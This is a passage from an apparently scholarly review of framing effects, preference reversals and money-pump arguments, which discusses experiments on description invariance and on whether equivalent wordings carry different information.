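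An investigator can easily leave out part of an outcome. Tversky and Kahneman describe a telephone survey about a company making a small profit during a recession. When the company cut wages by 7% with no inflation, 62% of respondents called this unfair. When it raised wages by 5% with 12% inflation, 22% did. Real wages fall by about the same amount in both cases (7% and 6%), and Tversky and Kahneman treat the difference in answers as a money illusion. But a worker with a fixed mortgage payment has less money to pay it after the cut and more after the raise. Some respondents may have had such differences in mind.

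If people could count anything as part of an outcome, though, nobody would ever violate invariance. A student who switches in the disease problem could claim that 200 people being saved and 400 people dying are different outcomes to her. To exclude such claims, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Using this rule to support the argument for invariance would be circular, because the argument was supposed to establish that rationality requires indifference between the two descriptions. The argument is most convincing when people themselves say they care only about the outcomes listed, as many would about a small bet for money.

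### Whether people accept invariance on reflection

Another argument avoids the problem of defining outcomes by appealing to people's own standards:

1. If people who understand a principle of choice want to follow it, they make an error by their own standards when they violate it.
2. People who understand that two frames describe the same problem want to answer both in the same way.
3. Therefore, they make an error by their own standards when they answer differently.

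The first premise is close to the understanding/acceptance principle, Slovic and Tversky's 1974 term for the idea that the better people understand a truly rational principle, the more they will accept it. Kahneman wrote in 2000 that the decision maker should consider both problems and judge for herself whether they differ enough to justify different choices.

Tversky and Kahneman's evidence for the second premise comes from several occasions when they showed the same people both versions of the disease problem and discussed their inconsistent answers with them. Many still wanted to choose the sure option when the description was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent, which made their wishes impossible to satisfy together.

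Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to a visual illusion in which one line still looks longer than another after a person has learned that it isn't. She can measure the lines with a ruler, but she has no similar way to check whether to save 200 people for certain or gamble on saving all 600. She may find that her answers conflict and still not know which one to change. The comparison fits the marble lotteries better, because she can check that one option is at least as good as the other for every colour.

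McKenzie and colleagues point out that Tversky and Kahneman didn't report how many people they asked or how many wanted to be consistent. Deborah Frisch collected such figures in 1993. Among people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the versions should be treated alike.

McKenzie and colleagues summarize three of their own experiments, not yet published at the time, on whether people consider it an error to respond to wording and whether arguments change their minds. In one, participants read about a patient considering a new treatment. Her doctor could say either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick, and a pie chart showed that these were the same result. Participants read an argument that the patient should ignore the wording, an argument that the wording could reveal the doctor's attitude, both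 arguments, or neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's best interest to be influenced by the wording, and the arguments had no significant effect.

In another experiment, participants rated how lean or fatty some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market. They rated it once when it was described as "85% lean" and once when it was described as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side, 15% changed their ratings, mostly to make them equal. They then judged, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, before and after reading arguments for and against doing so.

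| Participants | Reasonableness before arguments | Reasonableness after arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gave different ratings | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Gave the same rating | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |

Most of the increase came from people who had been consistent from the start. On average, they still considered different ratings unreasonable, but less so than before. Only 2% of participants changed their ratings of the beef after reading the arguments.

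These two experiments are a limited test of whether people accept invariance, because the wording could carry information. A seller who mentions fat may be hinting that the beef is fattier than usual. Someone could therefore think it reasonable to rate the beef differently depending on how it is described, but still think that descriptions conveying the same information should get the same answer.

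The third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem, where it is less clear that the wording conveys anything extra. Participants answered both versions, and 71% chose the sure option when the description was about lives saved, compared with 55% when it was about lives lost. About 20% changed their choice with the frame. Participants then saw the versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall, 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among the others. Ratings hardly changed after participants read an argument for invariance and an argument that different descriptions can draw attention to different legitimate goals, such as guaranteeing that some people survive or creating a chance that everyone does.

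An average of 0.4 is close to neutral, so it is better evidence that people disagreed than that most supported answering differently. People who had just switched may also have been defending their own answers. In the beef and disease experiments, everyone read arguments on both sides, which could have cancelled each other out, though the separate arguments in the doctor experiment had no significant effect either. McKenzie and colleagues give no sample sizes, and their disease results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. They caution that differently worded arguments might have other effects, and note that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results in 2022 with another method.

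The appeal to people's own standards therefore works for only some people. On Frisch's figures, it applies to between half and two-thirds of those who switched in the disease problem. A defender of invariance could reply that the others haven't understood the principle, but would then need a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on whether they agree with it. Specialists who understand these principles well also disagree about them.

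### Paying to return to the start

A person might not mind being inconsistent but still mind losing money. This is the basis of the money-pump argument, which Tversky and Kahneman mention as a common defence of transitivity. Applied to preference reversals, it runs:

1. A person who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher will accept a series of trades that brings her back to where she started with less money.
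2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
3. Therefore, it is irrational to choose and price the bets in this way.

Suppose she owns the P-bet. She prices it at $7 and the $-bet at $9, but prefers the P-bet when she chooses between them. A trader can then make three trades with her.

| Step | What she holds | Change in her cash since the start |
|---|---|---|
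| Start | P-bet | $0 |
| She sells the P-bet for $7 | No bet | +$7 |
| She buys the $-bet for $9 | $-bet | −$2 |
| She swaps the $-bet for the P-bet | P-bet | −$2 |

She has the same bet as before and $2 less, and the trader can start again.

The second trade assumes that she would buy the $-bet at the price she stated for it. If $9 is only the lowest price at which she would sell it, she may not pay that much. If she would pay at most $6, the same three trades would leave her $1 richer. Changing the order of the trades doesn't avoid this problem, because she still has to buy the $-bet with cash to complete the cycle. Since selling prices tend to exceed buying prices, many of the prices in reversal experiments would be too high for this trade. The assumption is safer if the experimenter asks for the sum she considers exactly as good as the bet.

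A trader could exploit framing in a similar way. Someone might prefer $400 to an even chance of $300 or $500 when the outcomes are described as gains, but prefer the gamble when they are described as losses. If she starts with the gamble, the trader describes the options as gains and charges her $1 to swap it for the $400. He then describes them as losses and charges her $1 to swap back. She ends up with the original gamble and $2 less. This works only if the trader controls the descriptions and she accepts the second swap even though it undoes the first.

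### Trying the arbitrage on real people

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran such a money pump in an experiment published in 1985, which Braga describes. Participants started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs, and priced all the bets. They then repeated the task. In the arbitrage group, the experimenters told participants that they might have to make any trade consistent with their answers, but didn't mention a money pump. After each run, the experimenters took these participants through one round of trades for every pair on which they had reversed.

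| Run | Reversals per person, arbitrage group | Reversals per person, other group | Average price gap, arbitrage group | Average price gap, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.42 | 1.89 | $3.27 | $4.79 |
| Second | 1.60 | 1.68 | $1.77 | $3.41 |

The price gap is the difference between a person's prices for the two bets in a pair on which she reversed. It is the amount she would lose in one round of trades. To deal with the difference between buying and selling prices, the experimenters also asked for prices without telling people to state their lowest selling price. The results were about the same, and the table combines both methods.

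Knowing that they might have to trade didn't make people reverse their preferences less often in the first run. Reversals fell by a third after people had lost money through arbitrage, and by a ninth in the other group. But the arbitrage group started with more reversals, and the two groups finished at nearly the same level, so part of the larger fall may be chance. The price gap is somewhat better evidence of learning, since it fell by 46% in the arbitrage group and 29% in the other.

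In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tested the money pump on its own. Each of 83 participants stated a preference and "fair" prices for one pair of bets at a time. Anyone who reversed had to make the losing trades for real, then answer again for the same pair until the answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of trades. On the second pair, 16 people reversed, and on the third, 7 did.

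By the third pair, 40 people had already lost money in this way, and only 1 of them reversed again, compared with 6 of the 43 who had never lost money. The lesson evidently carried over to new bets. But Braga points out that participants had no chance of playing any of the bets, so it didn't matter which ones they liked. Someone could have avoided every loss by always choosing the bet she liked less and pricing it higher. The experiment shows that people can quickly learn to give matching answers when mismatches cost them money, but not that they learn what the bets are worth to them.

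### Whether markets and practice remove reversals

James Cox and David Grether used auctions instead of a money pump in an experiment published in 1996. In one auction, five people each stated the price at which they would sell a bet. Whoever stated the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. In another, the price fell steadily until only one seller remained. A separate group priced bets under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme. Everyone priced each bet five times in a row and later chose between the two bets. The table shows reversals among participants whose earnings depended on their decisions.

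| Procedure | Usual reversal, first price | Usual reversal, fifth price | Opposite reversal, first price | Opposite reversal, fifth price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 75.0% | 27.8% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Falling-price auction | 62.1% | 31.0% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Becker-DeGroot-Marschak | 72.7% | 40.0% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is a share of the choices that could have produced that reversal. Some of these shares rest on very few choices. The 63.6%, for example, is 7 out of 11. By the fifth price, the usual reversal was no longer the more common one in either auction. It still was under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme, so repetition alone doesn't seem to have been enough to remove the pattern.

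The economist Charles Plott took these results as support for his discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback before their decisions express them, so reversals are beginners' mistakes. Slovic defends the rival view that people construct their preferences while answering.

Cox and Grether's data don't clearly favour Plott, because participants' prices tended to follow the previous market price. A seller can learn from the market price what others will accept, but not how much she would like to play the bet. Prices for $-bets also vary widely from person to person, so the second-lowest price, which sets the market price, is often far below the average. People who adjust towards it will lower their prices for $-bets much more than for P-bets, so the usual reversals will decline even if nobody has learned about her own preferences.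 Braga suggests testing this with an auction that sets a high market price. If people are merely following the market, reversals should persist or become more common.

Another possible explanation is that people simply learned from playing the $-bet that they could lose. Four out of five sellers in each auction had to play their bets, while a person under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme would have had to ask for about $8 to be equally likely to play. Sellers' first prices didn't reflect the possible loss, but later ones did.

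In 1994, Peter Bohm studied people with more relevant experience. Finance students and bank employees compared 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months with 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were imaginary, 62% to 81% of those who chose the earlier payment, depending on the group, priced the later one higher. In a group of 32 students bidding for real payments, 15% of those who chose the earlier payment and 18% of those who chose the later one priced the other payment higher. Real payments seem to have mattered more than expertise, because the experts' prices contradicted their choices as often as other people's did when the payments were imaginary. But the group bidding for real payments was small, and Bohm didn't test whether real payments would have the same effect on people without financial training.

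Bohm also asked 26 prospective buyers to choose between two used cars and bid for both. None bid more for the car they had not chosen, though four made equal bids. Braga doubts that we can learn much about bets from this result. Bohm likened a dull but reliable Volvo to a P-bet and a more enjoyable but less reliable Opel to a $-bet, but the pleasure of driving the Opel isn't a sum of money, so scale compatibility gives no reason to expect people to overprice the car.

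Outside the laboratory, people may get little chance to learn. Tversky and Kahneman argue that learning requires prompt and accurate feedback, but that the results of many important decisions arrive late and people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Competition doesn't always correct mistakes either. Donald Hausch and his co-authors found in 1981 that racetrack bettors, despite having money at stake and many opportunities to learn, underestimated the chance of their favourite finishing second or third. The error was large enough for others to profit from betting against them.

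People may also fail to notice inconsistency because it costs them so little. Glenn Harrison calculated that it cost participants in one reversal experiment an average of only 0.64 cents per decision. Braga replies that this is probably a lower limit, because it leaves out costs that depend on people's true cash equivalents, which nobody can observe. If a person's price for the P-bet is halfway between her true cash equivalent for the $-bet and her price for the $-bet, the real cost is four times what Harrison's method detects, which would still be only a few cents per decision.

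### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Philosophers who defend money-pump arguments don't claim that people often meet traders who would exploit them. Gustafsson argues that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on the situation she happens to be in, so if her preferences would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, argue that a person can be safe from exploitation without being consistent. They define invulnerability to money pumps formally, add a requirement of maximal opportunism, and show that behaviour can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions. To derive a consistent ranking of options, they have to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions, which a defender of consistency has to justify separately.

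An inconsistent person could protect herself with a rule never to complete a series of trades that would return her to an earlier holding with less money. If she owned the P-bet, she would sell it for $7 and buy the $-bet for $9, but refuse the final swap back to the P-bet. Her prices and choices would still conflict whenever she considered the bets apart from these trades.

She can also avoid the original money pump if she knows all three trades in advance. She can see that if she buys the $-bet, she will then swap it for the P-bet and end up with the P-bet and $2 less than she started with. By her own prices, she does better to stop after selling the P-bet for $7. Losing money to a better-informed trader isn't a sign of irrationality, so a money-pump argument is convincing only if it works on someone who knows the trades in advance.

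Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes modified money pumps that work even on people who plan ahead, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, offer another. Gustafsson's later book includes a version called the Upfront Money Pump. To apply it here, suppose the person's choices really do form a cycle: she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $8, and $8 to the P-bet. She owns the P-bet and knows that she will receive up to three offers, with the trading ending as soon as she accepts one:

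1. Pay 50 cents to keep the P-bet.
2. Swap the P-bet for the $-bet.
3. Swap the P-bet for $8.

She works backwards from the third offer, which she would accept because she prefers $8 to the P-bet. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with $8. She prefers the $-bet to $8, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with the $-bet. If she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet by more than 50 cents, she pays the 50 cents. She could have kept the P-bet for free by refusing all three offers.

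She could escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute. Rationality might still permit it, which would be enough for her to escape, but Gustafsson argues that it doesn't. When the third offer arrives, she prefers $8 to the P-bet, so refusing means acting against her own preference. If she changes her preferences to make the plan easier to follow, this suggests something was wrong with the original ones. And if she refuses only because she once made a plan, she is giving weight to a decision whose reasons no longer apply.

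These replies assume that only the options still open to her should matter at each step. Someone who thinks a rational person may also consider her earlier plans or holdings can reject these replies. *Money Pump with Foresight* itself questions whether being exploitable necessarily proves irrationality.

Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument condemns only cyclic preferences, which most people who make preference reversals don't seem to have. In the 1990 diagnosis, only about 10% of the reversals were cycles, and most of the rest involved overpricing the $-bet. In the Upfront Money Pump, someone who overprices only the $-bet would refuse the first two offers and take the $8, which is $1 more than her price for the P-bet. A trader can make her lose money only by holding her to the prices she stated, as the experimenters did in the arbitrage experiments.

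## Equivalent descriptions can carry different information

The argument that only outcomes matter depends on a person learning the same things about the outcomes from two equivalent descriptions. But a description usually comes from somebody who could have worded it differently, and the person hearing it may learn something from that choice of words. If so, she can have a good reason to respond differently to "85% lean" and "15% fat".

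### Logical equivalence and information equivalence

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish two senses of "equivalent". Two descriptions are logically equivalent if they must be true or false together, as with "85% of patients survive for at least five years after the treatment" and "15% of patients die within five years of the treatment". Two descriptions are information-equivalent if a listener can't infer anything relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them.

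In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie explain why it may seem that logically equivalent descriptions must also be information-equivalent. If A and B are logically equivalent, anyone who knows A can deduce B, so she can infer from A whatever she could have inferred from B. Learning A should therefore affect her decision in the same way as learning B.

That would be right if an experimenter could put the fact A directly into her head. In practice a speaker tells her A, so she also learns that he said "A" when he could have said "B". "He said A" and "he said B" are not logically equivalent, and she may be able to draw different conclusions from them.

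A rational person doesn't ignore relevant evidence, and a speaker's choice of words can be relevant evidence. Sher and McKenzie therefore replace description invariance with a weaker principle, which requires the same decision only when descriptions are information-equivalent. Under this principle, an experimenter can't show that a framing effect is irrational just by showing that the two descriptions were logically equivalent, because people may still have learned something relevant from the wording.

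### How a listener can infer a reference point

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to describe a thing by whatever has increased relative to a reference point, such as the thing's earlier, usual or expected level. If an empty glass is filled to the halfway line, the amount of water has increased, so speakers tend to call the glass half full. If a full glass is emptied to the same line, the amount of empty space has increased, so they are more likely to call it half empty.

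McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. According to a blog post, Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% called the cup half full when it had previously been empty, and 69% called it half empty when it had previously been full. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, put a similar question to 200 people in Japan and found a smaller difference. There, 79% chose "half empty" when the glass had previously been full, and 60% did when it had been empty.

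Suppose a listener hears that a glass is half empty and wonders whether it was full before. She starts out thinking that it was equally likely to have been full or empty. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should now assign to its having been full:

P(full | "half empty") = P("half empty" | full) × P(full) / P("half empty")

On McKenzie and Nelson's figures, speakers say "half empty" 69% of the time if the glass was full and 12% of the time if it was empty. The overall probability of hearing "half empty" is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.405, so her answer should be:

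0.69 × 0.5 / 0.405 = 0.85

If the speaker had said "half full" instead, the same calculation would give 0.31 × 0.5 / 0.595 = 0.26. Both descriptions are true of the glass, but she should reach opposite conclusions about its history. The inference is weaker with the Japanese speakers, whose choice of words depends less on that history.

| Speakers | Probability the glass was full, after "half empty" | Probability the glass was full, after "half full" |
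|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and Nelson | 85% | 26% |
| Honda and colleagues | 57% | 34% |

The phrase that speakers use less often is the stronger evidence. McKenzie and Nelson's speakers preferred "half full" overall, so hearing "half empty" should change the listener's belief by 35 percentage points and hearing "half full" by 24. The Japanese speakers preferred "half empty", so "half full" is more informative from them.

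Sher and McKenzie show that the argument holds for any pair of descriptions, "A" and "B". If speakers are more likely to say "A" rather than "B" when some condition is true than when it is false, the condition is more probable after "A" than after "B". If the condition also matters to the listener's decision, the descriptions are not information-equivalent. For a patient considering a new treatment, the condition might be that it saves more people than the usual treatment does.

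### Dice, cups and research teams

Sher and McKenzie used dice to test the account of how speakers choose a description. Each participant rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had one black side and five white sides. The experimenters had weighted some of the dice, so surprising results were common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks is more than a person would expect from a die with one black side and fewer than they would expect from a die with five.

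In McKenzie and Nelson's listener experiment, participants imagined hearing someone describe a glass after the amount of water had changed, and said whether it had previously been full or empty. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants were more likely to infer that the glass had been full if the speaker called it half empty rather than half full. They made this inference more readily than the one from "half full" to a previously empty glass, as the calculation above predicts. Similarly, they were more likely to think that fewer people had survived an old medical treatment if the new one was described as having a "50% survival rate" rather than a "50% mortality rate".

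Participants asked about a glass's history may guess what the experimenter is looking for. Sher and McKenzie therefore gave people one full cup and one empty cup and asked them, "just to get things started", to pour water from one to the other and place one on a marked spot. They asked some people for a half-full cup and others for a half-empty cup. Both cups held the same amount after pouring, so either one fitted the request. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had originally been full, and a later questionnaire showed that participants hadn't realized what the experiment was about.

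Speakers can also be unaware of what influences their wording. In the Japanese experiment, 47% of those who chose the expected phrase gave the earlier water level as a reason. Honda and colleagues then replaced the story with pictures. Participants estimated how much water was in a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then described a second glass filled to the halfway mark. They chose "half full" 52% of the time after the nearly empty glass and 33% after the nearly full one, but nobody who chose the expected phrase mentioned the first picture as a reason. A listener can therefore learn something from a speaker's wording that the speaker did not mean to communicate.

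A speaker's wording can be a clue to his opinion as well as to his reference point. In a 1989 experiment by Duchon and his co-authors, people playing research supervisors gave a team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie reversed the task by telling participants about either a brilliant team or an incompetent one, with the same success rate, and asking them to describe its record to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to mention successes when the team was brilliant. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker admires the team, and to fund it more generously.

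### Whether these inferences cause framing effects

People might draw these inferences but base their ratings of beef or basketball players on something else, such as the pleasant associations of "lean". Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) separated the inference from the wording in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. In their study, 414 students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and read about a player who "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots".

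One group rated the player's value to the team on a scale from 0 to 10. Another group instead estimated how a typical high school player performs. A third group read one of these estimates, together with both descriptions of the player (he made 40% and missed 60%), and then rated him. People in the third group differed only in whether their estimate came from someone who had read "made" or someone who had read "missed".

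| Task | "Made" | "Missed" |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the player from one description | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimate the typical player's shots made | 42.1% | 49.0% |
| Rate the player using another person's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

People who read "missed" thought that typical players were better, which made this player look worse. Giving these estimates to the third group was enough to create a gap of 1.04 points in its ratings, compared with 1.51 points in the first group. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant, but with only about 130 people in each comparison, inferences could have accounted for the whole framing effect or much less of it. The third group also saw the typical player's performance when rating this one, whereas someone who reads only "missed 60%" might not think about typical players unless asked. The experiment shows that inferences can produce a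 framing effect, but not that they usually do.

If people use the wording to fill in what they don't know, those who already know what is typical should respond to it less. Leong and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 364 people, who imagined scouting for a professional team and read about a possible recruit who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. Only 6 of 122 professional players did worse that season. Participants also took a six-question basketball quiz. The fitted gap in ratings between the two descriptions was 2.27 points for people who got every answer wrong and 0.56 for people who got every answer right. The same participants also rated a medical treatment described by its survival or mortality rate, and that gap was about 2.4 points regardless of how much they knew about basketball.

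Associations alone can't easily explain this pattern, since "missed" should sound as bad to a basketball fan as to anyone else. But the evidence isn't strong. The effect of basketball knowledge was only modestly significant (p = 0.036), and an unplanned analysis found it only among women. Men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

Research on how people test hypotheses provides similar evidence. In an experiment by McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2000), participants considered people who each had genotype A or B and personality type X or Y. Some participants tested the hypothesis "if a person has personality Y, she has genotype B", and others tested the logically equivalent hypothesis "if a person has genotype A, she has personality X". Participants then learned of one person with A and X and another with B and Y. Both people support either hypothesis, but most participants thought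 the person with the features named in their hypothesis was stronger evidence for it.

This can be reasonable because people tend to phrase hypotheses in terms of rare features, and rare combinations are better evidence. As Sher and McKenzie explain, finding a dwarf with eleven fingers would support a link between dwarfism and extra fingers much more strongly than finding a ten-fingered person who isn't a dwarf. When the hypotheses were about familiar matters and participants were reminded which features were rare, the framing effect almost disappeared.

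### People who notice the implied message

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who are better at inferring what a speaker thinks respond more to wording. It uses sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which states that the groups are equal but treats boys as the standard. A speaker who thinks boys are better is more likely to use this word order.

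In the first experiment, 597 participants read a report that girls and boys had performed equally well, worded with either girls or boys as the standard of comparison. They then said which group was naturally more skilled at maths. To measure participants' skill at inference, Holmes and colleagues asked them eight questions about journalists who privately believed a stereotype about two invented peoples. In some questions, participants had to predict which phrasing a journalist would choose, and in others they had to infer what a journalist believed from the phrasing.

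Participants who judged the standard group to be better at maths had given the expected answer to 80% of these questions, compared with 70% for the other participants. The difference was similar in further experiments about Canadian provinces and American states (83% against 75%). The difference is modest and correlational, but it goes in the direction the information account predicts. If framing effects came from careless reading, people who were good at working out a speaker's beliefs should have been less susceptible to them.

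People who noticed the wording were sometimes less influenced by it. Holmes and colleagues asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who didn't cite the sentences comparing the groups, 77% said boys were better at maths when boys were the standard of comparison, and 35% said so when girls were. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%. Citing the sentences made no significant difference when the groups were children from Montana and Wyoming, for whom participants had no clear stereotype about maths. Holmes and colleagues conclude that many people understood the hint that boys were better and rejected it, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

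The experiment also shows a limit to how much an inference from wording can justify. A reader may correctly infer that the writer thinks boys are better at maths, but this is a reason to agree only if the writer knows something the reader doesn't. Here the report gave evidence from about seven million test scores that boys and girls did equally well. The question also forced participants to choose one group even if they thought the groups were equal. They could state low confidence, though, and weighting the answers by confidence gave similar results.

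### The disease problem

In the basketball and beef experiments, people judge one thing and may not know what is typical. In the disease problem, they choose between two programs, both described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Even if the speaker's wording is a clue to his opinion, that clue can explain why people switch only if it favours one program over the other.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether a speaker's wording gives a clue to the speaker's preference in an unpublished experiment. Participants read complete descriptions of both programs, said which they preferred, and then described the programs to an imaginary committee by filling in blanks. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described its outcome as the number of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers are equally likely to prefer either program, a listener who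 hears the sure option described in terms of lives saved should infer a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or 63%, that the speaker prefers it. If she hears it described in terms of deaths, the probability is 27%.

This result doesn't carry over easily to the original problem. Participants tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms, as a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 will die, whichever program they preferred. Few produced the uniform wording that Tversky and Kahneman used, so it is unclear what a listener should infer from that wording. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown both that speakers choose these descriptions systematically and that this justifies how listeners respond.

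David Mandel offered a different explanation in 2014. He argued that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die", the descriptions aren't logically equivalent. If 300 people survived, the first would be true and the second false.

A person who reads the sentences this way has a good reason to switch. Suppose she thinks that any number of survivors from 200 to 600 is equally likely in the first version, and any number of deaths from 400 to 600 in the second. The sure option then saves 400 people on average in the first version and 100 in the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. These ranges are invented, but any chance of extra survivors would favor the sure option in the first version, and any chance of extra deaths would favor the gamble in the second.

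If Mandel's explanation is right, the effect should disappear when the sure options say "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". Kühberger's experiments came close to testing this. Naming both the 200 and the 400 in the sure option left no room for extra survivors, and the effect disappeared. Adding "exactly" is a better test, because it fixes one number without mentioning the other, and mentioning both could blur the reference point.

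The "at least" reading is also consistent with Kühberger's other result, that the effect disappeared when he deleted the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved. If the gamble is described only as a one-third chance of saving 600 people, readers can suppose that some people might survive in the other two-thirds of cases too.

McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this reading explains risky-choice framing in general, because similar effects occur with money. When an experimenter offers a sure gain or a sure loss of $100, people are unlikely to take the amount to mean "at least $100". The reading therefore does not easily explain why choices switch between the $300 and $500 versions of Tversky and Kahneman's money problem.

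### Framing effects that information does not explain

The argument that equivalent descriptions carry different information is strongest for attribute framing, where a speaker's wording can help a listener judge whether a number is high or low. Even there, it justifies the direction of the effect better than its size. If speakers' habits are as weak as those in the Japanese experiment, hearing "half empty" should raise the listener's probability only from 50% to 57%, so a listener who becomes nearly certain is overreacting.

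The lung cancer problem is less clear. Switching between survival and mortality figures affected experienced physicians as much as patients, although physicians should have had less to learn from the wording. Leong and colleagues reply that the imaginary cases gave physicians too little detail to apply what they knew, and that an expert on a disease may still not know the typical value of a given statistic. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test with experts unless the experimenter measures what they know, as the basketball quiz did. Both treatments are also described with the same wording, as the programs in the disease problem are, so the wording would have to be a clue in favour of surgery specifically, not just treatment in general.

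Differences in information explain very little about people's choices when they already have all the relevant numbers. In the marble lotteries, participants could see every prize and its probability, and nothing they could infer from the merged colours would make the worse lottery worth choosing. The same is true of the paired decisions in which most people chose a combination that was $10 worse whether they won or lost. McKenzie and colleagues accept that people can make errors of this kind, since the dominance principle doesn't depend on information equivalence, but they doubt that such carefully constructed problems are common outside the laboratory.

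### What a question's format can reveal

Procedure invariance has the same problem, because a respondent can learn something from the asker's choice between two procedures that cover the same options. The clearest example is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Countries that treat people as organ donors unless they opt out have much higher donation rates than countries where people must opt in. Sher and McKenzie describe a 2006 study by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein in which, when donation was the default, participants were more likely to infer that policymakers wanted people to be donors. Participants also took automatic enrolment in a retirement plan as implicit financial advice. An employee who knows little about pensions and trusts her employer might reasonably follow that advice.

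Seeing a second option can also give a person information about the first. A shopper may not know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but seeing another dictionary with 10,000 gives her some evidence that it is. People often rate an option higher in such a comparison than when they see it alone, and psychologists have usually explained this by saying that people weigh its features differently. In 2014, Sher and McKenzie tested whether the information from the second option could explain the difference instead, using the method that Leong and colleagues later used for basketball. Some participants saw one or two options and estimated the average and range of the unfamiliar feature. Others received these estimates and rated a single option. Leong and colleagues report that the estimates alone were enough to reproduce the difference in ratings.

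The reversals between choosing and pricing are harder to explain in this way. A person asked for a price might take the request as a sign that the asker cares more about the money than the chances, or as an invitation to bargain. But when Grether and Plott removed all mention of selling, reversals were about as frequent as before. People can also see every payoff and probability, so they have little left to infer about the bets. In the Warwick experiment, many people who always chose the P-bet still valued the $-bet above the most that the P-bet could pay. They stated that value by moving a slider, which gave them no new information about either bet.

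## When two descriptions pick out the same option

Invariance applies only to descriptions of the same option, but it doesn't define "same". Two descriptions might pick out the same option if an analyst would assign them the same outcomes and probabilities, if the chooser recognises them as equivalent, or if they don't differ in anything that could justify a preference. Someone can therefore violate invariance on one definition and satisfy it on another, even when the speaker's choice of words conveys no extra information.

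### The analyst's list of outcomes

Most experimenters list each option's possible outcomes with their probabilities, and treat two descriptions as describing the same option if they produce the same list. Anyone can check such a list without knowing what the chooser was thinking. This method works well for the marble lotteries, where a player has little reason to care about anything except the prizes and their probabilities.

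The method is less reliable when it isn't obvious what belongs on the list. Leonard Savage, who axiomatised expected utility in 1954, defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, object that real choices don't come with such descriptions. A person deciding whether to buy 100 shares of IBM or leave her money in the bank has to work out for herself in what circumstances the shares would do better. An analyst may think of different circumstances, and may then call her inconsistent for responding to a difference that matters to her. The wage survey had this problem because a list of real wages leaves out the worker's fixed mortgage payment.

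### Choices as pieces of text

Blume and colleagues avoid the analyst's list by starting from the text of a choice. In their model, an option is a short program with two ingredients. One is a test, which is a yes-or-no statement about the world, such as "the economy will be strong next year". The other is a primitive choice, such as buying 100 shares of IBM. A program can make the choice depend on the test:

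if t then a else b

The program "if t then a else b" means doing a if the test t is true and b if it is false. Tests can also contain "and" and "not", and programs can contain other programs.

Standard theory defines an option as a function from states of the world to outcomes, so an analyst must specify the states and outcomes first. Blume and colleagues start with only a person's preferences among programs. They prove that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, an analyst can find states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent her as maximizing expected utility. The states and outcomes are then part of her view of the problem, just as the probabilities and utilities are. Two programs that look equivalent to the analyst may be different options to her.

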